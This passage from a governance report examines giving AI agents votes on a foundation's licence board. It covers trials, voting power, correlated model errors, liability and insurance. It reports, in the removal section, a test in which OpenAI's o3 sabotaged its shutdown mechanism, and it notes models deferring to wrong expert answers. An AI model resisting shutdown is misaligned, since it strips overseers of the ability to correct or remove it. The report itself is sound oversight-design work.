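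The foundation's motion raises the same issue. Apache-2.0, unlike the GPL, would let a company distribute a product built on the project's code and keep its own additions closed. If the developer of the AI members' model wants to use the project that way, it gains from the two votes that carried the motion. A model trained largely on one company's idea of a helpful answer about licences could favour that company's interests without anyone intending it.

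Many boards would expect a human member who worked for a company affected by a decision to declare the interest, and perhaps to abstain. The foundation should apply the same rule to the AI member when a decision affects its developer, any vendor that adapted the model, or whoever operates it. If the rule would exclude an employee of the developer from the vote, it should exclude the agent too.

An agent's instructions are harder to inspect than a person's employment, because the developer, the vendor and the operator can each give the agent standing instructions that the other members never see. One sentence such as "prefer widely used permissive licences" could decide a close vote. The foundation should make disclosure of these instructions a condition of the seat, so that every member can read them and see when they change. Disclosure won't reveal a preference that comes from training.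 To test for one, the foundation can run the same case several times, changing only the name of the company that benefits, and check that the agent's vote stays the same.

An agent may also hold information that it ought to keep from some of the people it works with. Chourasia (2026), an industry adviser, asks in the opinion piece *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* how AI agents would handle sensitive investigations or hostile takeovers, where a company restricts who knows what. A licence board would face a similar problem if one vendor's agent both sat on the board and helped an applicant prepare its request. The contract should rule that out, or at least require separate accounts and records.

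The agent could also step outside its role. Telling it not to may not be enough, because it can misread an instruction or fail to follow it. An AI member only needs to read the papers and submit a vote, so the foundation should use technical controls to stop it from emailing contributors, editing the minutes or publishing a licence.

### A trial before the appointment

Before giving an agent any role, the foundation can test it on decisions its members have already made. The foundation should choose 60 of these, give the agent the papers that the members had at the time, and compare its votes with the outcomes. The agent must not have seen those outcomes, which is difficult to ensure for bodies like OSI, whose discussions are on the web and may be in the model's training data. Decisions made after the model's training ended are safest, followed by confidential ones. The foundation should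 also block web access during the trial and keep the answers on a system that the agent can't reach.

If the agent agrees with 54 of the 60 decisions, its agreement rate is 90%. Because 60 cases is a small sample, the 95% interval is wide, from about 80% to 95%, so the agent's long-run rate on similar decisions could plausibly be as low as 80%.

An agent that agrees with the board can still be wrong, because the board may have been wrong. Suppose all 60 decisions were yes or no, and lawyers later find that the board got six wrong. An agent that disagreed with the board on exactly those six was right every time. An agent that disagreed on six others repeated all the board's mistakes and added six of its own, so it was right on only 48, or 80%. Yet both agents agreed with the board 90% of the time. The foundation can tell them apart only by having independent lawyers review the cases without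 knowing which answer came from the agent. The lawyers should review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, since any mistakes the agent shares with the board will be among the agreements.

The mix of cases matters just as much. If the board approved 54 of the 60 requests, a program that always votes yes would also score 90%. SKAI's near-unanimous record in Kazakhstan is weak evidence for the same reason. A trial with 30 approvals and 30 refusals would reveal such a program, as long as the foundation reports the two groups separately. Each group's score would be less certain, however, because it would be based on only 30 cases. Agreement on 27 of 30 refusals is also 90%, but the interval is about 74% to 97%.

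Past decisions are also mostly easy ones. When a body's votes are nearly always unanimous, the 60 cases may include no close votes, which are the ones where an AI member could change the result. The foundation should therefore write some cases itself, with lawyers agreeing beforehand on what a good answer must contain. Its relicensing motion would be a good model for one. The table lists further checks that reuse the trial cases.

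| What to check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Reword each case and change the order of the arguments | The vote changes although the facts have not |
| Missing facts | Remove one essential document from ten cases | The agent votes without asking for it |
| Sources | Compare every quotation with the original | Any invented clause, decision or consent |
| Loyalty | Change only the name of the company that benefits | The vote follows the name |
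| Scope | Offer the agent a tool that it has no permission to use | The agent tries to use it |

The foundation could also give the same cases to two or three lawyers who have never served on the board, and compare the agent's score with theirs. If the agent agrees with 90% of the past decisions, that looks respectable when the lawyers agree with only 85%, but not when they agree with 98%. The lawyers' written reasons would also show which disagreements are reasonable and which are mistakes.

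The result applies only to the version that took the trial, with the instructions and documents it had then. If the supplier updates the model, the foundation should repeat the trial before it relies on the agent again. It should also test its two AI members together, because they may fail on the same cases if both run on the same model.

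## Work out what the AI votes do to the result

The foundation's two AI members hold two of the seven votes on its licence board, or 29%. If both run on the same model, they may vote alike almost every time, which would give them more influence on the results than 29% suggests. Whether that helps the board depends on how often the AI members are right when the human members disagree.

### How often a vote decides the result

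A vote is pivotal if casting it the other way would change the result. In the foundation's 4 to 3 vote, all four votes in favour were pivotal. The Banzhaf index, a common way to compare members' voting power in general, is based on how often each member would be pivotal if all members were equally likely to vote for or against, whatever the others did.

On a board of seven independent members, a member's vote decides the result when the other six split 3 to 3. This happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote, or 31% of cases.

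If the two AI members always vote alike, the pair is pivotal whenever the five humans split 3 to 2, which happens in 20 of the 32 ways the humans can vote, or 62.5%. Each human is now pivotal in only 25% of cases, because the other four humans must split 3 to 1 and the AI pair must side with the one in the minority. The pair therefore has two and a half times a human's chance of deciding the result, with only twice the votes.

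These percentages measure the members' relative power, not how often the pair will decide a real vote. Licence boards are usually unanimous, so the pair can affect only the few decisions on which the human members disagree.

Voters also tend to be least reliable on those decisions. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models vote on whether pieces of code were correct. One vote decided about 16% of the cases. The majority was right in 62.1% of these close cases, compared with 82.4% overall. Shu then replaced one model's vote, chosen at random, with the result of running some of the code's tests. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points in the close cases and didn't change in the others, since one vote can't reverse a wider margin.

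### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each member independently chooses the right one with the same probability p. Enlarging the board makes its majority more likely to be right if p is above one half, and more likely to be wrong if p is below one half.

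If each member of a board has a chance p of being right, and the number of members N is odd, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(N,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(N−k) for every k from (N+1)/2 to N. C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on a blockchain, uses this formula for its juries and warns that shared sources of information make a panel effectively smaller.

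If members vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five humans is right in 83.7% of cases, and a majority of seven voters in 87.4%. Adding two AI members to the five humans leaves the figure at 83.7% if the AI members have the same 70% accuracy but always vote alike.

The pair can change the result only when the humans split 3 to 2, which happens in 44.1% of cases if each member is right 70% of the time. In such a split, two votes on each side cancel out and one is left over, so the human majority is right no more often than a single member. When the pair decides the result, it is also right 70% of the time. An AI pair therefore improves this board only if it is more accurate than one human member.

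| Licence board | Accuracy of the AI pair | Chance of a right majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five humans | no AI members | 83.7% |
| Five humans and an identical AI pair | 50% | 74.9% |
| Five humans and an identical AI pair | 70% | 83.7% |
| Five humans and an identical AI pair | 90% | 92.5% |

At 90% accuracy, the pair clearly improves the board's decisions, and the board also does slightly better than the AI would alone. But the pair's effect depends on its accuracy when the humans are split, which may be lower than its average. If the pair were right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on 3 to 2 splits, the board's accuracy would fall to 79.3%.

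By the same reasoning, the foundation's 4 to 3 result gives little support to relicensing. Two humans and the pair voted for it, and three humans voted against. If the pair counts as one opinion, there are three opinions on each side, and if each is 70% accurate, the majority is as likely to be wrong as right. If the pair is instead 90% accurate, the chance that relicensing was the right answer rises to 79%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie give a similar example in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), with 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of those where they split 8 to 6.

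All these figures depend on assumptions that a real board only partly meets. One is that the humans make their mistakes independently of each other and of the AI pair, but they read the same papers and hear the same lawyer. Another is that each member is equally accurate on every question, but some licensing questions are much harder than others.

The jury theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. There is one, at least in principle, to whether the foundation may relicense without the 38 missing contributors. But whether wider adoption is worth giving up copyleft is partly a choice between values, so the theorem can't show that more voters would decide it better. The pivotal-vote calculation still applies to that question, and it shows whose preferences would prevail.

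### How often different models make the same mistakes

Measurements suggest that running the foundation's two AI members on models from different companies would do less than one would expect to make their votes more independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

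A shared mistake on a multiple-choice test may also come from a faulty answer key, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions. In that paper, GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model gave the same wrong answer on 10 (67%) of the 15 questions that both missed. Chance would have produced 31% agreement, but 15 questions is a small sample.

Researchers often express the overlap in models' errors as an effective number of independent votes. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which falls from n votes when ρ is 0 to a single vote when ρ is 1.

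In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset. For six of the nine models, removing just that model made the panel more accurate. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

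The panel was still more accurate when all nine models agreed, getting 90.9% of those questions right and 63.1% of the rest. But it was wrong on 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts, whereas nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. A board that treats agreement among its AI members as near-proof would be badly overconfident.

People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. Those annotators labelled sentences separately, so board members who discuss a case before voting may be less independent.

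Newer models are more accurate than older ones, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On a second dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the models individually averaged 71%.

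If the foundation's two AI members had this correlation of 0.56 and the same 70% accuracy as the humans, the board's majority would be right in 85.3% of cases. The two seats would add 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 if the AI members were independent.

Adding weaker models can make a panel's votes more independent but improve its accuracy only slightly. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. A foundation shouldn't seat a poor model just because its mistakes differ from the other models' mistakes.

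Models can agree on a wrong answer because they share a convention, as well as because they share a gap in knowledge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found consensus across models useful for checking reasoning, but also examined six science questions on which four models agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of these were grading errors. On the other four questions, the models had all failed for the same reason. On one, they all gave a reaction's energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. On a licence board, the models might all apply the general rule that permissive code can go into a copyleft project, which may not hold for the foundation's two licences.

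A foundation that wants two different models needs a better test of difference than which company made each one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two texts. Across ten separate benchmarks, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The researchers have not yet shown that choosing models this way improves a group's decisions.

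None of these tests used licensing questions, so the foundation should check in its own trial how often the AI members get the same cases wrong. If each gets 6 of 60 cases wrong and their mistakes are independent, they would both be wrong on fewer than one case on average. If they are both wrong on four, the correlation between their errors is about 0.63, and the second AI member's vote adds little information.

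### How members change their votes after seeing an AI's

So far the AI members have had no influence on how the humans vote. But an AI member that gives its opinion before the vote can influence them, which gives it more power than its vote alone. If one human always follows the two AI members, the three form a bloc that is pivotal in 14 of 16 cases (87.5%).

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested such influence on 348 people recruited online. They made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, first alone and then after advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each system was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. They relied too much on the advice when the systems largely agreed. A single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform,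 while wide disagreement confused people. Two AI members that run on the same model will rarely disagree, so their agreement may persuade the human members more than it should.

The reasons an AI gives with its vote can also affect the result. In the moral-judgement experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's answers had no significant influence when given without reasons, and participants described their source as a "soulless machine". Participants who saw the same answers with reasons changed their judgements and were more satisfied with them. Explanations make an AI member's votes easier to check, but they can also make a wrong vote more persuasive.

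AI can influence people without recommending anything. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 13.8% of participants who reflected on a policy question with an AI's guidance switched their stance, compared with 6.4% of the control group. Over the whole experiment, including the group discussion, opinions changed by a similar amount in both groups. The guidance therefore seems to have led people to change their minds sooner, with no sign that it steered them towards one side.

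These experiments do not establish how often a human reviewer on a licence board would catch a wrong AI recommendation. The foundation could measure this by including 20 recommendations that its lawyers know to be wrong in a set of practice papers. If a member catches 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

That rate matters more when the AI has votes. Suppose each of the five humans independently catches a wrong recommendation 70% of the time. If the AI only advises, three humans are enough to reject the recommendation, and at least three will catch the mistake in 84% of cases. If the AI pair also votes for its own recommendation, at least four humans must catch the mistake, which happens in only 53% of cases.

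AI members can defer as well. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), language models answered 49.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt included neutral filler text, but only 30.0% when it attributed a wrong answer to an expert. A wrong answer attributed to a majority misled them less. On a licence board, an AI member that has read a lawyer's conclusion may repeat it, and the human members could mistake the repetition for a second opinion.

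### The DAO-AI study and voters that follow the majority

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 real proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, received the proposal, the forum discussion, similar past proposals, market data and the votes so far. It then chose one option and gave a reason. The researchers compared its choices with the recorded votes, so the agent had no effect on the results.

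The agent's choice matched the final result in 92.5% of cases, while the average human voter matched it in 76.6%. On the average proposal, 91% of voters chose the same option as the agent, whether counted by headcount or by voting power. In a comparison weighted by voting power, the agent scored 0.912 and human voters 0.908, so its advantage almost disappeared.

Most of these proposals were lopsided, with the winning option getting a median of 99% of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had 60% or less, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. The agent still matched 91.7% of results when it voted at the start, without the running tally or the discussion, so seeing the tally doesn't explain its high overall score.

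A preference for change may explain more of it. The agent matched 99.1% of results on two-option proposals that called for a change to the system, but only 63.7% on those that didn't. An agent that backed nearly every change would show this pattern if most changes passed, so a program that always votes for change would be a tougher comparison than the average voter.

An agent that matches the result may also still have voted badly. Capponi and colleagues tried to measure the quality of decisions by checking whether the DAO's token rose in price around the time of each one. For most types of proposal, the price rose after 46% to 52% of the choices the agent supported, compared with 46% to 48% of the DAOs' own decisions. Both ranges are close to chance, and many things can move a token's price over a few days, so this is weak evidence that the agent votes well.

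If the AI members always voted with the human majority, they would change no results. The foundation's board would still be right 83.7% of the time, but a 3 to 2 decision would appear in the minutes as 5 to 2 and look better supported than it was. AI votes improve a decision only when they are right, the human majority is wrong, and there are enough of them to change the result. A 92.5% match with past results doesn't show how often that would happen.

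A voter like this could still be useful in a large DAO. Capponi and colleagues note that turnout often falls well below 10%, and they see the agent as a possible substitute for an average voter. That could help a DAO reach its quorum. A board of seven would benefit less, because its human members can be expected to attend.

### Rules for seats, order, ties, abstention and quorum

The foundation should let one model fill at most one seat, whatever instructions or name each copy has, because a second copy adds a vote but very little information. If the foundation wants a second AI member, it should choose a different model and use the trial to check that the two don't share most of their mistakes. It could also require every motion to win a majority of both the whole board and its human members. Two AI members could then block a motion that the humans supported 3 to 2, but they couldn't pass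 one that most of the humans opposed.

With one AI member and five humans, the board has six votes and can tie. If tied motions fail, the AI member can block a motion that the humans support 3 to 2 but can't pass one that they oppose 3 to 2. Shu proves that this asymmetry holds for any even-sized panel where ties fail. In the foundation's relicensing vote, a single AI member voting in favour would have tied the vote 3 to 3, and the project would still have kept its licence.

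Keeping the current position after a tie is usually safer for relicensing, which is hard to undo, but it can harm the foundation if a settlement offer is about to expire. For urgent decisions like that, the foundation could give a human chair the casting vote. It should never give the casting vote to an AI member, because that member would have two votes in a tie, where one vote is already decisive.

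The human members should each record a provisional vote and a short reason before they see the AI member's opinion. The AI member should submit its vote without seeing theirs, and its papers should leave out lawyers' conclusions where possible. The chair can then reveal all the votes together, and the board can discuss them before the final vote. This keeps the benefit of discussion and records who changed their mind. If most changes over a year are towards the AI member's position, the foundation should ask its lawyers to check whether those changes were improvements.

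An AI member will sometimes have to abstain, for example because of a conflict of interest. If two AI members run on the same model, a conflict that disqualifies one disqualifies both. The rules must define how abstentions count. Suppose both AI members abstain and the humans vote 3 to 2 in favour. The motion passes if it needs a majority of the votes cast, but fails if it needs four of the seven members, because abstaining then has the same effect as voting against.

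AI members should not count toward the quorum, even where the law would allow it. They can attend every meeting, so their influence grows whenever a human is absent. Under the foundation's current quorum of five, three humans and two AI members could hold a valid meeting. If the AI members voted alike, their votes would decide the result for 75% of the possible combinations of human votes, and one human could side with them and outvote the other two. Since the board has only five human members, the foundation should require four of them for a quorum.

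## Settle who answers for the decision

If the foundation publishes its project under Apache-2.0 after the 4 to 3 vote, a contributor who never consented may want somebody to explain the decision, pay for it or lose a seat over it. The two AI members cast half the winning votes, but they can do very little of this. If nobody else can properly do it either, there is an accountability gap.

### Holding a member to account

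A court, or whoever appointed them, can demand that a human member explain their vote. An AI member can also give reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the vote. People invent reasons afterwards too, but a person who lies under oath risks a penalty. An AI member is easier to examine in one respect, because the foundation can give the same version the same papers with one fact changed and see whether the vote changes. This works only if the foundation has kept the papers and instructions and the supplier still runs that version.

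Suing an AI member would be useless because it owns nothing to pay damages with. More fundamentally, an AI agent currently has no legal duties to breach, because the law imposes duties on persons (O'Keefe, 2025, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*).

Courts can also disqualify an unfit director, in Britain for up to 15 years, and the ban applies at every company. To disqualify an AI member, a court would have to decide whether to ban the model or only the one copy, with its particular instructions. If it banned only that copy, the vendor could supply another the next day.

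Criminal law poses a further problem because it usually requires intent. Bar and Bench explains that Indian courts convict a company by attributing to it the intentions of the people who direct it. If an AI member made the decision, there may be no human intention to attribute, and the company could escape conviction as well.

Removal is the easiest sanction to apply, since the foundation can cut off the AI member's access. That prevents another bad vote, but there is little reason to think the threat of removal makes an AI member more careful, as it might a person. The agent must also be unable to interfere with its removal. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. An AI member that can only read papers and submit a vote has no obvious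 way to sabotage its removal.

A lawyer who pushed through an unlawful licence change might struggle to find new clients, whereas an AI member has no career to damage. Its developer has a reputation, but one licence board's mistake would barely affect a company with millions of customers. The same mistake would do more harm to a small vendor that sells AI members to boards.

### The responsibility gap

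In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither could have predicted, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it could be unfair to blame its programmers, who may have warned of the risk, or its commander, who didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

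In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) separated punishment from compensation. A company can pay a robot's victims even if nobody is guilty, but many people also want to see a wrongdoer punished. Danaher warned that they may pick a scapegoat.

Some philosophers reply that the problem is old and manageable. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. An all-human board can have the same problem. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology.

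Others think an organisation can fill the gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior person accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous machine does. Bar and Bench's article similarly suggests that Indian boards make a named human director accountable for the mandate of a non-voting AI observer. The foundation could name a director to answer for its AI members. Injured people would then have somebody to question, and the director would have a reason to watch the votes closely. But the director may not deserve blame for a vote nobody could have foreseen, and few people would take the post without insurance and the power to suspend an AI member.

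Matthias's argument is strongest when an AI agent decides thousands of requests alone, because nobody can check every decision. It is much weaker for a board that votes a few times a month on papers every member can read. Everyone also knew that the foundation had not reached 38 contributors, so the people who let the new licence take effect could hardly claim that the AI members had surprised them.

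### The organisation and the people who instruct the AI

An organisation usually can't avoid liability by blaming its AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about claiming a bereavement fare. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website (quoted in Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). According to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02.

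The case came before a small-claims tribunal, so other courts need not follow it. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, adds that nobody appears to have given evidence about who designed or programmed the chatbot. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on when a developer is liable, and none on which directors are. Bar and Bench reports that India's securities regulator explicitly holds the firms it regulates "solely responsible" for the output of any AI tool they deploy, even if another company built it.

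The law can treat someone outside a board as a shadow director if the board habitually follows their instructions. In Britain, a shadow director can owe a director's duties. A professional does not become a shadow director merely because directors take their advice. India has a similar rule. Bar and Bench argues that if an Indian board habitually followed an AI system as Vital's board did, liability would fall on whoever configured the system, deployed it or habitually deferred to it.

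The rule would probably not apply to anyone in the foundation's case. English courts have required that at least a governing majority of the board habitually follow the outsider's directions. A vendor that controlled both AI members through hidden instructions would control only two of seven votes, and one close vote does not establish a habit. The developer of a general-purpose model is even further from directing a particular board. A vendor would be at much greater risk if it wrote "prefer widely used permissive licences" into an AI system's instructions and the human members nearly always adopted that system's opinions.

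### Blame and the nearest human

Blame may instead fall on somebody who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became unreliable, and much of the blame fell on the pilots who suddenly had to take over.

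On a licence board, the human closest to the AI member's vote may be the staff member who loads the papers or signs the ballot, as somebody may have to do for SKAI. This person can't change the model and may not understand the vote, but their name is on the record. The foundation should state in writing what the signature confirms, for example that the ballot matches the AI member's output. It should also log who chose the papers and who wrote the instructions.

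Human members who rely on the AI can be blamed with more justification. Vogel, senior forensics manager at Loxton Forensics, warns in the press release *AI in the boardroom* that South African directors who adopt AI output as their own decision risk personal liability. Vogel recommends that directors have human experts validate the output and then reach their own decision.

### Colleagues in an unincorporated group

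Members of a DAO or informal project may be liable for its debts if the group is legally a partnership, because general partners may have to pay those debts with their own money. On 18 November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a federal court in California refused to dismiss claims against some investors in Lido, a DAO that offers a crypto-asset service. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains that the plaintiff had sufficiently alleged that the DAO was a partnership, so these investors might be liable as general partners.

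Participation in governance was central to the ruling. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO’s Actions* quotes the judge relying on the allegation that two investment firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, "participated in Lido DAO governance". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) adds that the court did not require the formalities of a partnership, because in California a partnership can be oral or implied.

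Courts ruled similarly in two other Californian cases. According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, one court said that holders of bZx DAO's voting tokens could be general partners. Another accepted, in a default judgment, that the regulator had pleaded enough facts to treat Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association. None of these rulings followed a full trial. Goldman notes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that the Lido claim could still fail, and that forming a suitable legal entity would have protected the investors.

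If a token holder lets an AI agent vote, the agent's votes are legally the holder's own, so an agent that votes on every proposal could make a passive investor look like an active participant. A member of a general partnership also can't count on a vote against a decision for protection, because partners normally share liability for what the partnership does.

### Claims against the developer

The European Union's revised product liability rules make it easier to claim against an AI developer, but only for certain kinds of harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. AI systems and other software count as products, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), and AI developers count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. An injured person must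 show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

The directive lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial loss, which is what most bad licensing decisions cause. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but that exclusion would probably not protect a company that sells an AI member built on a free model.

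The foundation would therefore depend mainly on its contract with the supplier, which may cap what the supplier has to pay. It may also be hard to identify the right supplier, because an AI member could pass part of its work, such as tracing who owns the code, to another company's agent. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent and are already inadequate for such combinations.

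### AI exclusions in directors' insurance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance helps pay for claims against the people who run an organisation. Until recently, most policies covered AI-related claims because nothing excluded them, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, published three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover harm such as injury and property damage, so they don't by themselves change a foundation's D&O cover.

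The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and related policies. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". If the foundation's policy contained this wording, the insurer could refuse to defend any of the five human members over the licence change, including the three who voted against it, because AI votes carried the motion.

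The number of policies with such wording is unknown. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that there was no leading court case on AI exclusions and that some insurers might charge a higher premium instead of excluding the risk. Courts read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, and the National Law Review article suggests that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text may be ambiguous. The foundation would find that argument hard to make, because its AI members are plainly AI under any definition.

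Insurance coverage also depends on when the lawsuit is filed. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that D&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy period. If the board votes in 2026 and a contributor sues in 2029, the 2029 policy normally applies, including any AI exclusion the insurer has added since the vote. If the foundation merges with another organisation between the vote and the lawsuit, a claim about conduct both before and after the merger may not be covered by either the old policy or the new one.

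The foundation can also lose its insurance cover by answering the application form carelessly. If it says that AI only assists the board when two AI members have votes that count, the insurer may try to cancel the policy when a serious claim arrives.

Other policies are unlikely to fill the gap. Many cyber insurers now cover AI explicitly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But cyber policies tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder, and one with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in each type of policy, which may leave no single policy with comprehensive cover. Specialist cover is scarce, though Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50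 million.

Insurers especially fear one model causing many claims at once. Infosecurity Magazine reports an Aon executive's view that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. If hundreds of boards used the same model as a voting member, one misunderstanding of the GPL could lead to claims against many of them. Before appointing an AI member, the foundation should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the human members are covered for decisions in which AI votes count.

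### Which version held the seat

The foundation has to know which system it appointed before it can question or remove an AI member. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI system's action to the person or company behind it, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another by the goals each pursues.

To establish thin identity, the foundation should save the model version, the instructions, the papers, the output and the operator's name for each vote. Thick identity is harder to establish because AI systems are easy to copy. If both AI members run on the same model with the same instructions, it is unclear whether they are two members or one member with two seats.

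Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly, so punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. Similarly, the foundation would change very little by removing one AI member for a bad vote and keeping its copy. But different instructions or memories could give two copies different goals, so sharing a model doesn't settle the question.

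An AI agent can receive a new model, new instructions and new memories, and Arbel and colleagues see no clear point at which these updates make it a different agent. A human director also changes over time, but keeps the seat because the electors chose a person. The foundation, however, chose its AI member based on a trial that tested only one version of it.

The appointment should therefore name the model version, the standing instructions and the operator. If any of them changes, the appointment should lapse until the appointing body renews it. Renewal should require a new trial if the model or its instructions have changed. New board papers needn't cause a lapse, since every member receives them. The contract should also bar the supplier from updating the model without notice.

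A lawsuit may begin after the supplier has retired the version of the model that voted. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But a court can use a stored model only if somebody agrees to run it, and the model won't reproduce the vote without the original instructions and papers.

### Legal personhood as a remedy

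Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI agents run. It could be sued in its own name, hold property and make contracts. The law would require it to disclose its owners, and a secure digital certificate would show which actions were its own.

Their case for the A-corp starts from the limits of human liability, since the person behind an AI agent may be insolvent, abroad or unable to monitor every step. They compare holding only that person liable to punishing only Wal-Mart when one of its employees commits murder. They also argue that a competent AI agent, conscious or not, would respond to the threat of losing money or computing power, because it needs both to pursue its goals.

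The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that this may shield the humans behind it from liability. An owner could put the agent into a company with almost no money, and an injured person who won in court would then have almost nothing to collect. Bar and Bench says that Europe abandoned a 2017 proposal for "electronic personhood" because of this risk. It adds that Indian courts recognise some deities as legal persons, but that an identified human always acts for the deity and is accountable.

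Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "automated companies" run by AI agents. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each company would need a human administrator and would be liable for damage its AI systems caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability.

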